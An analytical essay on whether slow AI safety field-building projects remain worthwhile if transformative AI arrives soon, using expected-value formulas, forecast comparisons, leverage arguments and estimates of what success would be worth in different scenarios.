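# Reasons to Keep Building the AI Safety Field for the Long Term if Transformative AI Arrives Soon

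## What is long-horizon field-building, and why do short timelines count against it?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. A central part of it is alignment research, which seeks ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Field-building is work that adds to a research field's people, institutions, knowledge and standing. It differs from doing the research itself, such as testing whether a language model deceives its users. Examples of field-building include setting up a doctoral programme, hiring the first members of a new research group, writing a textbook, persuading a machine-learning conference to open a track for safety papers, and running a student group that introduces undergraduates to the subject.

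Many of these efforts take years to produce results. The payoff lag of a project is the time between its start and its main benefits, and a long-horizon project, or slow project, has a lag of five years or more. A doctorate alone usually takes four to six years, and the graduate's most useful work tends to come later. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning for AI, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the lag of a book at about five years, which includes planning it, winning a contract, writing it, waiting for the publisher, and then a year or more before it has much effect. New fields take longer. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in it. Both the long lag and the size of the payoff come from compounding growth, as early members recruit and teach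 later ones.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. Forecasters rarely agree on a threshold for it. Ord's is the point where AI could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose that point because he expects it to disrupt any plan that matures afterwards. AI timelines are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and are best given as probability distributions. Short timelines put its arrival within about five years.

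Two quantities determine how much short timelines reduce a slow project's expected value. The survival probability, S, is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the time the project delivers its benefits. The residual value, r, is the share of the project's value that remains if transformative AI arrives first.

### The obsolescence argument

One blunt case against slow work comes from inside the field-building community. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human safety researchers "will be largely obsolete" once AI can automate 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely. If humans still control the AI systems at that point, the post argues, those systems will do the alignment research, so "fieldbuilding is on a deadline".

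According to this argument, alignment research is remote work, mostly reading, writing, coding and running experiments on distant computers. A system that can do nearly all remote work can therefore do alignment research, and its owner can run many copies at once. After that point nobody needs additional human researchers, so a project to supply them has to do so earlier. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish in the early 2030s, years after some forecasters expect such systems to exist.

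The argument is stronger when it covers both outcomes. If humans lose control of the AI systems, a doctoral programme's graduates will have expertise that no longer decides anything. If humans keep control, AI will do the work the graduates trained for. In both cases r is close to zero, so the value of the slow project depends entirely on S. The project also takes time away from urgent research now, because the people best able to supervise students are often the people best able to do that research.

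The post therefore recommends that university groups concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years, and that organizers who already do useful research protect that time instead of running more events. It also suggests steering technically skilled students who could not contribute to technical safety within three years towards governance, on the grounds that newcomers can catch up faster there. One commenter disputed the preference for graduate students, saying that people without much experience in AI safety have often produced some of the best work. If that is right, student groups may produce useful work sooner than their critics assume, and short timelines would reduce their value less than that of doctoral programmes.

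### How soon the deadline might fall

The shortest current forecasts rely heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, spent eleven weeks studying how far Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses AI to speed up its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

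Five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) turned that estimate into dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They work at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. They read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given that outcome less than a 4% chance. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) within a year. Cotra is one of the forecasters the 2025 advice to university groups relied on, and in November 2023 her median estimate for the 99% threshold was thirteen years away.

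Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a standing question on a public forecasting website. It had about 1,800 forecasters in the copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events). The two sources define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently.

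| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues, same date | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
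| Metaculus, March 2026, in the copy saved by Longterm Wiki | One system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and meets further conditions, including robotic skills | September 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, survey of April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |

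Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differing definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to beat strong professionals in every desk occupation, and the panel was predicting when most of its members would agree that this had happened. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to master only one occupation. The first row matters most for someone deciding whether to train alignment researchers, because it concerns the most similar job. Even that forecast is an imperfect guide, since a system that excels at making AI more capable might be worse at making it safe, and none of these forecasts measures the difference. The Metaculus date is hard to use because, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, its definition is too strict in including robotics and too loose in that a system could meet it and still be unable to help automate scientific research.

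Recent track records favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In the Institute's own survey, for example, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert about 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed.

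There are also reasons to doubt 2027. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data on staff AI use inside OpenAI and Google, which show systems managing much shorter tasks in real work than the fast forecasts project, with the gap widening. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data and METR studied only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they looked at. Zvi, in the newsletter post *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts most of the recent shift but still puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events take longer.

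Forecasts of this kind also change faster than a slow project can. A doctoral programme designed around one of the forecasts below would have needed redesigning before its first students sat their exams. The 2025 advice reproduced a distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project that put half the probability on 2027 or earlier, with 19% on 2025 alone. 2025 passed without the event, and by the time Ord wrote his essay Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was 2030. Then the forecasts shortened again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an Automated Coder, a milestone for software engineering only, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as slightly shorter in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and the jump to 2027 came in November.

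### Five replies of two kinds

Defenders of slow projects have five main arguments. One of them disputes S and the other four dispute r.

The hedging argument is that the short forecast may be wrong, and if it is, a field that stopped training people in 2026 will have too few trained people in the 2030s. This argument gives no reason to keep building the field for the long term if the short forecast is right.

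The other four reasons are meant to hold even if transformative AI arrives soon. The first is that automated alignment research, done largely by AI systems, will still need people who know enough to choose its questions and check its answers. The second is that some safety and governance work will remain after the first transformative systems arrive, and it will need trained people. The third is that governments listen to scholars with established academic standing, which could matter a great deal when officials have to decide quickly. The fourth is that once mainstream machine-learning researchers treat safety as an ordinary part of good work, they will carry that habit into the companies that build the systems.

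Proponents of the obsolescence argument can answer the case for hedging by defending their forecast. The claim about choosing and checking is harder for them to answer, because AI being able to do a job does not imply that people add nothing to it. The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher compares a company that has only AI researchers with one that has only human researchers. A company could prefer the first to the second and still do better with both. The Indian Express reports that human researchers at Anthropic remain in control of the process and use the models largely as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. How long people will keep adding something is an empirical question that the 99% threshold does not settle.

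Credibility and norms also take time to develop. A professor with twenty years of standing may well be useful to a government in 2027, but a student she admits that year will have no standing yet. Evidence that past field-building is helping now is therefore weak evidence for starting more of it, at least for anyone who accepts the short forecast.

### Having value and being the best use

That last point depends on a distinction that people in this debate often miss. A slow project has value if the world is better with it than without it, but it is the best use of the next person or dollar only if no other use would achieve more. For example, a senior researcher with one free day a week could supervise a doctoral student whose main results will appear in 2031, or she could test a model that a company plans to release next spring. Supervising the student may be clearly worthwhile, but it would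 still be the wrong choice if testing the model would achieve more.

Critics of slow work mostly dispute the second claim. Read literally, "largely obsolete" disputes the first, but the advice that follows in *Advice for AI safety university group organizers* is milder. It recommends that organizers keep their groups alive even if timelines are short, since new capable students arrive every year and timelines could turn out longer than expected. It objects to spending scarce researcher time on organizing.

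Ord, who defends long-horizon work, also accepts in his Forethought essay that early arrival of transformative AI lowers the value of slow projects, and that safety work is more valuable now because it is more neglected than it will be later. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He bases this on his own forecast of about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, and on the observation that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. The share would be lower under the AI Futures Project's dates.

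So a defender who shows that r is well above zero has shown that slow projects are worth something, but still has to compare them with urgent work. If urgent work comes out ahead, the next hour should go to it, but it doesn't follow that existing programmes should close. Closing a programme is also likely to be harder to reverse than redirecting new effort. The 2025 advice notes that finding a successor for a student group is much easier than reviving the group after it has died, and the same is probably true of a research group or a doctoral programme.

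## How much value does a slow project lose when the arrival date is uncertain?

Suppose a slow project is worth V if its benefits arrive before transformative AI does, which has probability S, and r × V if they arrive after it. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives:

expected value = V × [S + (1 − S) × r]

The share of V that the project loses is therefore (1 − S) × (1 − r), which is the chance of finishing too late multiplied by the share of the value that lateness destroys. A project loses everything only if it is certain to be late and worthless when late. The obsolescence argument holds only if S and r are both near zero.

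### A book under three forecasts

Ord's own example is that he had come to think there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight. Another book would have a payoff lag of about five years, and he puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about 1 in 5, so S is 0.8. Even if the book becomes worthless when the AI arrives (r = 0), it keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected. If r is 0.3, it keeps 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86%.

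A second author, writing the same book, has a median forecast of four years. More than half of the probability falls before the book has its effect, so S is below one half. How far below depends on the shape of the forecast, and 0.45 is plausible for one that peaks early and then tails off slowly. With that S, the book keeps 45% of its value if r is zero and about 62% if r is 0.3. A third author is 90% sure that the AI will arrive within three years, which makes S at most 0.1.

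| Author's forecast | S for a five-year project | Share of V kept if r = 0 | Share of V kept if r = 0.3 | How many times better than urgent work the project must be (r = 0, then r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's, 1 in 5 within five years | 0.80 | 80% | 86% | 1.25, 1.2 |
| Median four years away | 0.45 | 45% | 62% | 2.2, 1.6 |
| 90% sure of arrival within three years | 0.10 | 10% | 37% | 10, 2.7 |

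The last column assumes that the urgent alternative delivers its full value immediately. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured r, which depends on how long human work stays useful after the first transformative systems. The choice of r matters more to people who expect AI soon. Raising it from 0 to 0.3 adds 27 percentage points for the author who expects AI within three years and six for Ord.

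Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarised a July interview in which Ord said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, a small loss if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends heavily on how often such projects turn up. Ord's essay describes a more modest advantage of several times over the second-best option. That is enough to make up for the loss in the first two rows of the table, but in the third only if r is well above zero.

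The formula also assumes that a project delivers everything on one date, which few do. If half of a training programme's benefits come after three years and half after seven, each half needs its own S, and the early half loses less. V can change too. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago, and that by 2035 the leading companies, the governments in power and the core techniques may all have changed. A slow project built around the details of today's systems could lose much of its value even without transformative AI, whereas one that teaches people to do research well is safer. Finally, the formula accounts for probability but not for whether the same effort does more good in some scenarios than in others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) treats this as a separate factor.

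### Why Ord spreads his forecast so widely

Ord's 1 in 5 comes from a forecast with a median of 2038, a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years, and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. He gives two reasons for such a wide forecast in the Forethought essay.

Well-informed people still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. They come from different fields and draw on evidence that no single person is in a good position to judge, so anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that nearly all of the others are wrong. The forecasters are also unsure themselves. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. The research group Epoch AI collected leading estimates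 that same year, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

The forecasts are all right-skewed, peaking within a few years and then trailing off over decades. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but its 80% interval stretched past 2050. Ord divided the forecast by US presidential term. The probabilities were 28% for the current term (which ends in January 2029), 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later years.

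Those four numbers give S directly. A project that would pay off by January 2029 has a 72% chance of doing so before the AI arrives, one that would pay off by January 2033 has a 37% chance, and one that would pay off by January 2037 has a 24% chance. Most of the loss comes in the first seven years. After that S falls more slowly, and another four years of delay lower it by 13 points. So even the forecast of Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, gave an eleven-year project about a one-in-four chance of finishing in time.

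Ord told Wiblin that rising benchmark scores are not enough to tell how many benchmarks remain, that companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on computing power at the recent rate, and that the biggest recent gains came in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and training can repeat the problem endlessly. He also thinks AI may need further conceptual breakthroughs. For these reasons he puts the middle of his own forecast as late as 2038, though he said he couldn't exclude arrival within nine months.

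### What a single year hides

The median is the date at which S equals one half, but a planner needs to know S at the date when the project delivers its benefits. Two forecasters can share a median of 2038 and still disagree about that value. If one is nearly certain that the AI will arrive between 2036 and 2040 and the other holds Ord's forecast, a five-year project started in 2026 loses almost nothing under the first forecast and a fifth of its value under the second.

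Treating the median as a deadline is a mistake in the other direction. Someone who hears a median of 2030 in early 2026 may give full value to a three-year project and none to a six-year one, although there is a substantial chance that the first will be late and that the second will be in time. Planning only for the most likely period doesn't help either. Kokotajlo's forecast gave the highest probability, 35%, to the next presidential term, so a plan that worked only in that term would have failed about two times in three.

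Naming a year can also damage forecasters' credibility. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they then thought most likely, although their medians were somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a note to the website saying so. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published a later forecast for AI that can code autonomously, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported it as a move from 2027 to the early 2030s. Ord expects more of this if 2027 passes quietly, and he worries that the public will dismiss the whole community that warned about AI. That would directly hurt field-builders, who depend on universities, students and officials taking the subject seriously.

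### The same uncertainty inside an AI company

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from its systems. One of its core premises, the uncertain timelines assumption, is that nobody knows when highly capable AI will be developed, so a broad range of dates is plausible, including early ones. Shah, Irpan and colleagues define highly capable AI as a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they use "short timelines" to mean reaching that level before the end of this decade.

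They support the assumption partly with the spread of published forecasts and partly with those forecasts' poor record. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later examined 95 predictions about AI and found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts.

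Shah and colleagues conclude from this that a developer needs an "anytime" approach, with safety measures it can put in place quickly whenever they become necessary. They therefore focus on measures that fit into the way companies already build AI, and leave out more foundational research that could take many years to produce results, though they accept that it might eventually make AI safer.

Ord starts from nearly the same premise and recommends more slow work. The two positions are compatible because a company that builds these systems needs something ready whenever they become dangerous, while Ord is advising everyone who works on the problem. He told Wiblin that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on every plausible timeframe, though each individual needn't cover them all. A developer is well placed to cover the shortest timeframes. But if other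 developers follow the same reasoning, much of the foundational work falls to universities and independent groups, which long-term field-building creates.

### Does disagreement justify a broad distribution?

Lasting disagreement is a good reason to be unsure of the date, but it does not show that the date is late. Kokotajlo's forecast was also broad, yet it gave a five-year project less than a 50% chance of finishing in time. The 80% in the book example comes from where Ord places his median, and a reader can accept everything he says about breadth and still reject that median.

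His case for taking other forecasters seriously supports a lower figure. He suggests that blending the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable approach. The S of a blend is the weighted average of the separate values. Mixing Ord's own 0.80 equally with the 0.45 of a forecaster whose median is four years away gives about 0.63. Weighting that forecaster three times as heavily as Ord gives about 0.54. If r is zero, Ord's book would then keep between half and two thirds of its value. The loss is roughly twice what he calculated, though a good project would often still be worth doing.

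Forecasters also may not deserve equal weight. Some of the spread comes from people forecasting different things under the same name, and Todd found that some forecasters have done better than others. Older forecasts have also tended to move earlier. Shah and colleagues report that Cotra's median for transformative AI moved from 2052 to 2040 within two years, and that the date by which surveyed AI researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. If a group of forecasters keeps revising in the same direction, outsiders have some reason to go further in that direction than the group has.

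The evidence supports leaning towards the short end of the range without discarding the rest. Todd scored predictions about the near future, and a forecaster can be right about next year's benchmark results but wrong about how much progress is still needed after them. Kokotajlo's dates have moved later as well as earlier.

### What has changed since March 2026

Ord's essay came out on 18 March 2026, and Kokotajlo's numbers in it were out of date within weeks. In its next update, the AI Futures Project moved its medians for AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier. Ord had used the same milestone when he split the probabilities by presidential term. If Ord was using the immediately preceding forecast, the update moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028 or 2029 and put close to half of his probability in the current term, up from 28%.

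The change came partly from new measurements, which led Kokotajlo to estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months rather than every five and a half. It also came partly from judgement. He had assumed that before a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI, the AI would have to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he lowered that to one year. Nobody knows the right value, and changing it can shift a forecast considerably. Eli Lifland, who works on the same forecasting model with the same data, had a median for that milestone two years later than Kokotajlo's.

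The project's November forecast went further. In the same month Paul Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of its foundation, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*, a Japanese news report. Ord's median was still 2038 in July, though that was before METR reported on Anthropic. Naam still rejects the fast forecasts altogether. The disagreement Ord relied on therefore remains, but the shortest forecasts have become shorter.

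The AI Futures Project's November forecast implies a low S for a five-year project begun now, perhaps 0.2, although that number is a guess. Averaging it equally with Ord's 0.8 gives 0.5, so the project would keep about half its value if r is zero and 65% if r is 0.3. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, but a planner needs to include that possibility, which would raise S. Zvi notes that AI companies or governments may act together to limit the pace, which would lengthen timelines. How much this adds to S depends more on politics than on technology.

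### If arrival within three years looks nearly certain

Hedging against a later arrival does little to justify a five-year project for someone who is 90% sure that transformative AI will arrive before the project is finished. With only a 10% chance of a later arrival, the project would have to be ten times as good as the urgent alternative, unless r is well above zero. The case for slow work therefore has to rest on what the work is still worth after the AI arrives.

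That much confidence is unusual, but some people may have it. A forecaster at the top of the AI Futures Project's range, with 65% before 2028, could easily reach 90% by late 2029. Such a person should probably do urgent work. A funder need not make the same choice, because a funder has to weigh the views of many forecasters and can pay different people to prepare for different dates. Ord also warns against deciding based on the prospect of regret. He told Wiblin that spending four years on something that AI then makes pointless would feel foolish, but the decision could still have been right when the person made it.

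### Bets that pay off only if AI comes early

Planning for early arrival also has drawbacks if transformative AI arrives late. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond preparing for it and are betting on it, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything they are doing.

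In *Import AI 405* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sorted policies by whether he would regret them if his timelines were wrong. His "no regret" list included independent testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at the leading companies. He also gave three examples of policies he might regret. Extreme security could make staff miserable and slow progress until companies abandoned it. Mandatory third-party testing before release could create friction and a political backlash, which he saw previewed in the fight over SB 1047, a California AI bill. Dramatic public warnings about specific misuses could lead officials to ignore later warnings if the misuses never happened.

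Clark lists costly measures such as mandatory testing because short timelines may call for them, and he leaves the choice open. Just before the list, he asks whether the "no regret" measures would be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answers "almost certainly not". Read alone, the passage on mandatory testing could be mistaken for a case against regulation.

His problem is the reverse of the book author's. Suppose a policy does V of good if AI arrives early and C of harm if it doesn't, and S is the probability that it doesn't. The policy's expected value is then V × (1 − S) − C × S. With S at 0.8, the policy is worth adopting only if the good is more than four times the harm. With S at 0.45, it is worth adopting even if the good is slightly smaller than the harm. Someone who comes to expect AI sooner should therefore become more willing to take such bets and less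 willing to start slow projects.

Clark's safe list includes some slow projects, such as an independent testing profession, which takes years to build. He expects it to be useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040, but he doesn't list 2027. Clark's third risky policy, the loud warning, can also hurt slow work directly. If officials stop listening after a false alarm, researchers who spent a decade earning their attention lose part of what they built.

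## Does extra work count for more if transformative AI arrives early?

Which timeline to prepare for depends on leverage as well as probability. Leverage is how much good the same effort would do if a given timeline turned out to be the true one. Suppose a researcher thinks late arrival is twice as likely as early arrival, but that a year of preparing for early arrival would cut the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points if AI comes early, while a year of preparing for late arrival would cut it by one point if AI comes late. The expected reduction is then one point for early arrival (a third of three) and two thirds of a point for late arrival, so she should prepare for early arrival even though it is less likely.

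The formula V × [S + (1 − S) × r] gives good work the same weight whenever transformative AI arrives. It therefore overestimates the value of slow projects if leverage is higher in early scenarios, and underestimates it if leverage is higher in late ones. Someone who thinks leverage is higher in early scenarios can accept Ord's broad forecast and still reject his advice.

### A break-even example

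Suppose transformative AI arrives early with probability 0.4 or late with probability 0.6, and that a given piece of work does twice as much good if AI arrives early. A fast project delivers one unit of work in both cases, so its expected value is 0.4 × 2 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. A slow project delivers V if AI arrives late but only a fraction r = 0.2 of V if AI arrives early, so its expected value is 0.4 × 2 × 0.2V + 0.6V = 0.76V.

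The two projects are equally good when V is 1.4 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.84, meaning the slow project delivers about 1.84 times as much as the fast one in the late world. If leverage were the same in both worlds, 1.47 times would be enough. If early arrival instead leaves the slow project with 0.2 units however large V is, the threshold rises from 1.84 to about 2.1.

Doubling the leverage of early arrival changes this comparison as much as raising the probability of early arrival from 0.40 to 0.57. The table gives the break-even V for other values of leverage and r, with the probability held at 0.40.

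| Leverage of early arrival, compared with late | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| The same | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| Twice as much | 2.33 | 1.84 | 1.40 |
| Three times as much | 3.00 | 2.14 | 1.50 |

The bar never rises above 1 ÷ r, however large leverage becomes. That limit is 5 when r is 0.2, and there is no limit when r is zero. Leverage therefore matters most to people who think slow work becomes worthless once the AI arrives. The bar also depends on the forecast. With leverage at 2 and r at 0.2, it is about 1.4 for someone who shares Ord's 1 in 5 chance of early arrival and about 3.5 for someone who puts that chance at 80%.

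### Why leverage might be higher if AI arrives early

The most common reason to think extra work counts for more if AI arrives early is neglectedness: few people will have worked on making AI safe, so each of them matters more. Oscar Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that the world does not yet take a near-term intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI capability as AI speeds up its own development) very seriously, so the people who do have outsized influence. Ord says in his Forethought essay that neglectedness sometimes outweighs the chance of finishing too late. On his own forecast for a five-year project, a premium of just over 25% for urgent work would be enough to outweigh that chance.

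Early scenarios are also easier to plan for. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, the companies, techniques and political leaders involved will probably be familiar. Delaney contrasts this with a scenario in which AI arrives after a long slump in the field and does not use large language models, where it is much less clear what anyone should do now.

Someone who prepares for early arrival has time to make a new plan if AI arrives late, but someone who prepares for late arrival doesn't have that time if it arrives early. A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, and work aimed at long timelines to transfer less well to shorter ones. Delaney makes an exception for plans such as community building, which need years of sequential work that nobody can rush at the end.

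### Why leverage might be higher if AI arrives late

Many people in AI safety are still junior. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2030s, they will be running departments and advising ministers, so a year of their work will go further. Some work only succeeds if there is time for its steps to happen in sequence, as with certain international agreements, or for growth to compound, as with a movement. Delaney also suggests that late arrival may be politically easier if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to heed advocates of AI safety regulation. The best possible futures may also be easier to reach if society has had longer to prepare.

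Estimates of the overall risk can favor focusing on either early or late scenarios. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall will expect most of the danger to lie in unusually fast scenarios. In Delaney's illustration, the typical catastrophe might then happen at about the 20th percentile of the forecast, well before the median date. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may conclude that humanity can only avoid it in slower scenarios, and that effort should go toward those.

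The logistic success curve, which Delaney cites for the second of these views, can account for both. In this model, a fixed amount of effort changes the odds of catastrophe by a fixed ratio, so it changes the probability most when that probability is near 50%. The change is roughly proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of catastrophe. If p is 30% for early arrival and 5% for late arrival, effort does about four times as much good in the early case. If p is 95% for early arrival and 60% for late, effort does about five times as much good in the late case. Two people who agree on timelines can therefore disagree about which scenario to work on because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

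Delaney finds it hard to say how these considerations balance, but thinks the reasons for acting on shorter timelines are slightly stronger and suggests aiming at roughly the 30th percentile of the forecast. Whether that leaves time for slow projects depends on whose forecast is used. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 reached its 30th percentile soon after January 2029, before a five-year project started now would yield results. Ord's 30th percentile falls between 2031 and 2038, which could leave enough time.

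### What success would be worth

Most of these reasons concern how much a person can reduce the risk. In Forethought's January note, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that the value of the future also matters, because avoiding a disaster is worth more if a good future follows. They compare three scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

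In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops transformative AI first. Better software drives a rapid rise in capabilities, few governments or industries outside software have adopted AI widely, and no binding international agreement exists. The safety community is fairly rich because of its investments in AI companies, but can't spend most of the money effectively in time. In 2035 the developer is probably still American but could be Chinese. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better, and progress after automation is probably slower. By 2045 the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower still. The safety community has had twenty more years to learn and grow, though it may struggle to find good uses for its money if the field is crowded or the important work has moved to China.

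MacAskill and Taylor then distinguish two ways of having an impact. One is to reduce the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The value of doing this is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other is to improve the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup. The value of doing this is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance that humanity avoids a takeover.

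For the first kind of work, they needed to estimate how good the future would be in each scenario. They simplified by counting only the chance of a near-best future, and each of them separately estimated the probabilities of four conditions for reaching one. Each probability in the table assumes that there is no takeover and the conditions in the rows above it hold.

| Condition | 2027 (Taylor, MacAskill) | 2035 (Taylor, MacAskill) | 2045 (Taylor, MacAskill) |
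|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They do not lock in mistaken values or fail to bargain with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
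| Stated product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Success is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 by Taylor's estimates, and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's. If AI is equally likely to arrive in either year, someone working to prevent a takeover should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if she could cut the risk more in that case than in 2035, by at least the same factor. In the break-even example, these estimates mean that early arrival has twice the leverage only for someone who could cut the risk 2.6 to 3.1 times as much if AI came early.

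The future looks best in the middle scenario because a later date has two opposing effects. A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning, which makes it harder for a few people to seize power than it would be in 2027. But a later date also makes China more likely to lead, and both of them put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains a decisive advantage, compared with between 7% and 22% for the United States. Someone who sees a smaller difference between the two countries would rate the 2045 scenario higher. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the 0.14 in that column, so on her numbers success is worth about 1.75 times as much in 2035 as in 2045, rather than the 1.93 in the note.

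Nearly all of the gap in value between success in 2027 and success in 2035 comes from the third and fourth conditions. The first two alone would make success in 2035 worth only about 4% more on Taylor's numbers and 6% more on MacAskill's. The third and fourth are also the hardest to estimate, since they concern the values of whoever holds power and how well those people think and bargain over the following century. Taylor calls her numbers for these two conditions "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he feels particularly unconfident about the fourth.

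They call the piece a rough research note and say that a slightly different model, or making the estimates on a different day, could easily have made 2027 come out highest. They began by expecting longer timelines to be better, but became less sure as they worked through the numbers, mainly because they had underrated how much more likely a Chinese lead becomes with time. They still stand by the method of counting the value of success as well as the chance of it. The ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 are too fragile to settle a close decision, but they cast doubt on the idea that early scenarios have several times more leverage for everyone.

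### Why workers and funders get different advice

MacAskill and Taylor still think some people should focus on the early scenarios. They think researchers and policymakers who already know the subject well and can start work immediately could plausibly reduce takeover risk by more than the required extra 30–50% if transformative AI arrives soon. The shortage would then be of people, because there would be little time to train anyone new.

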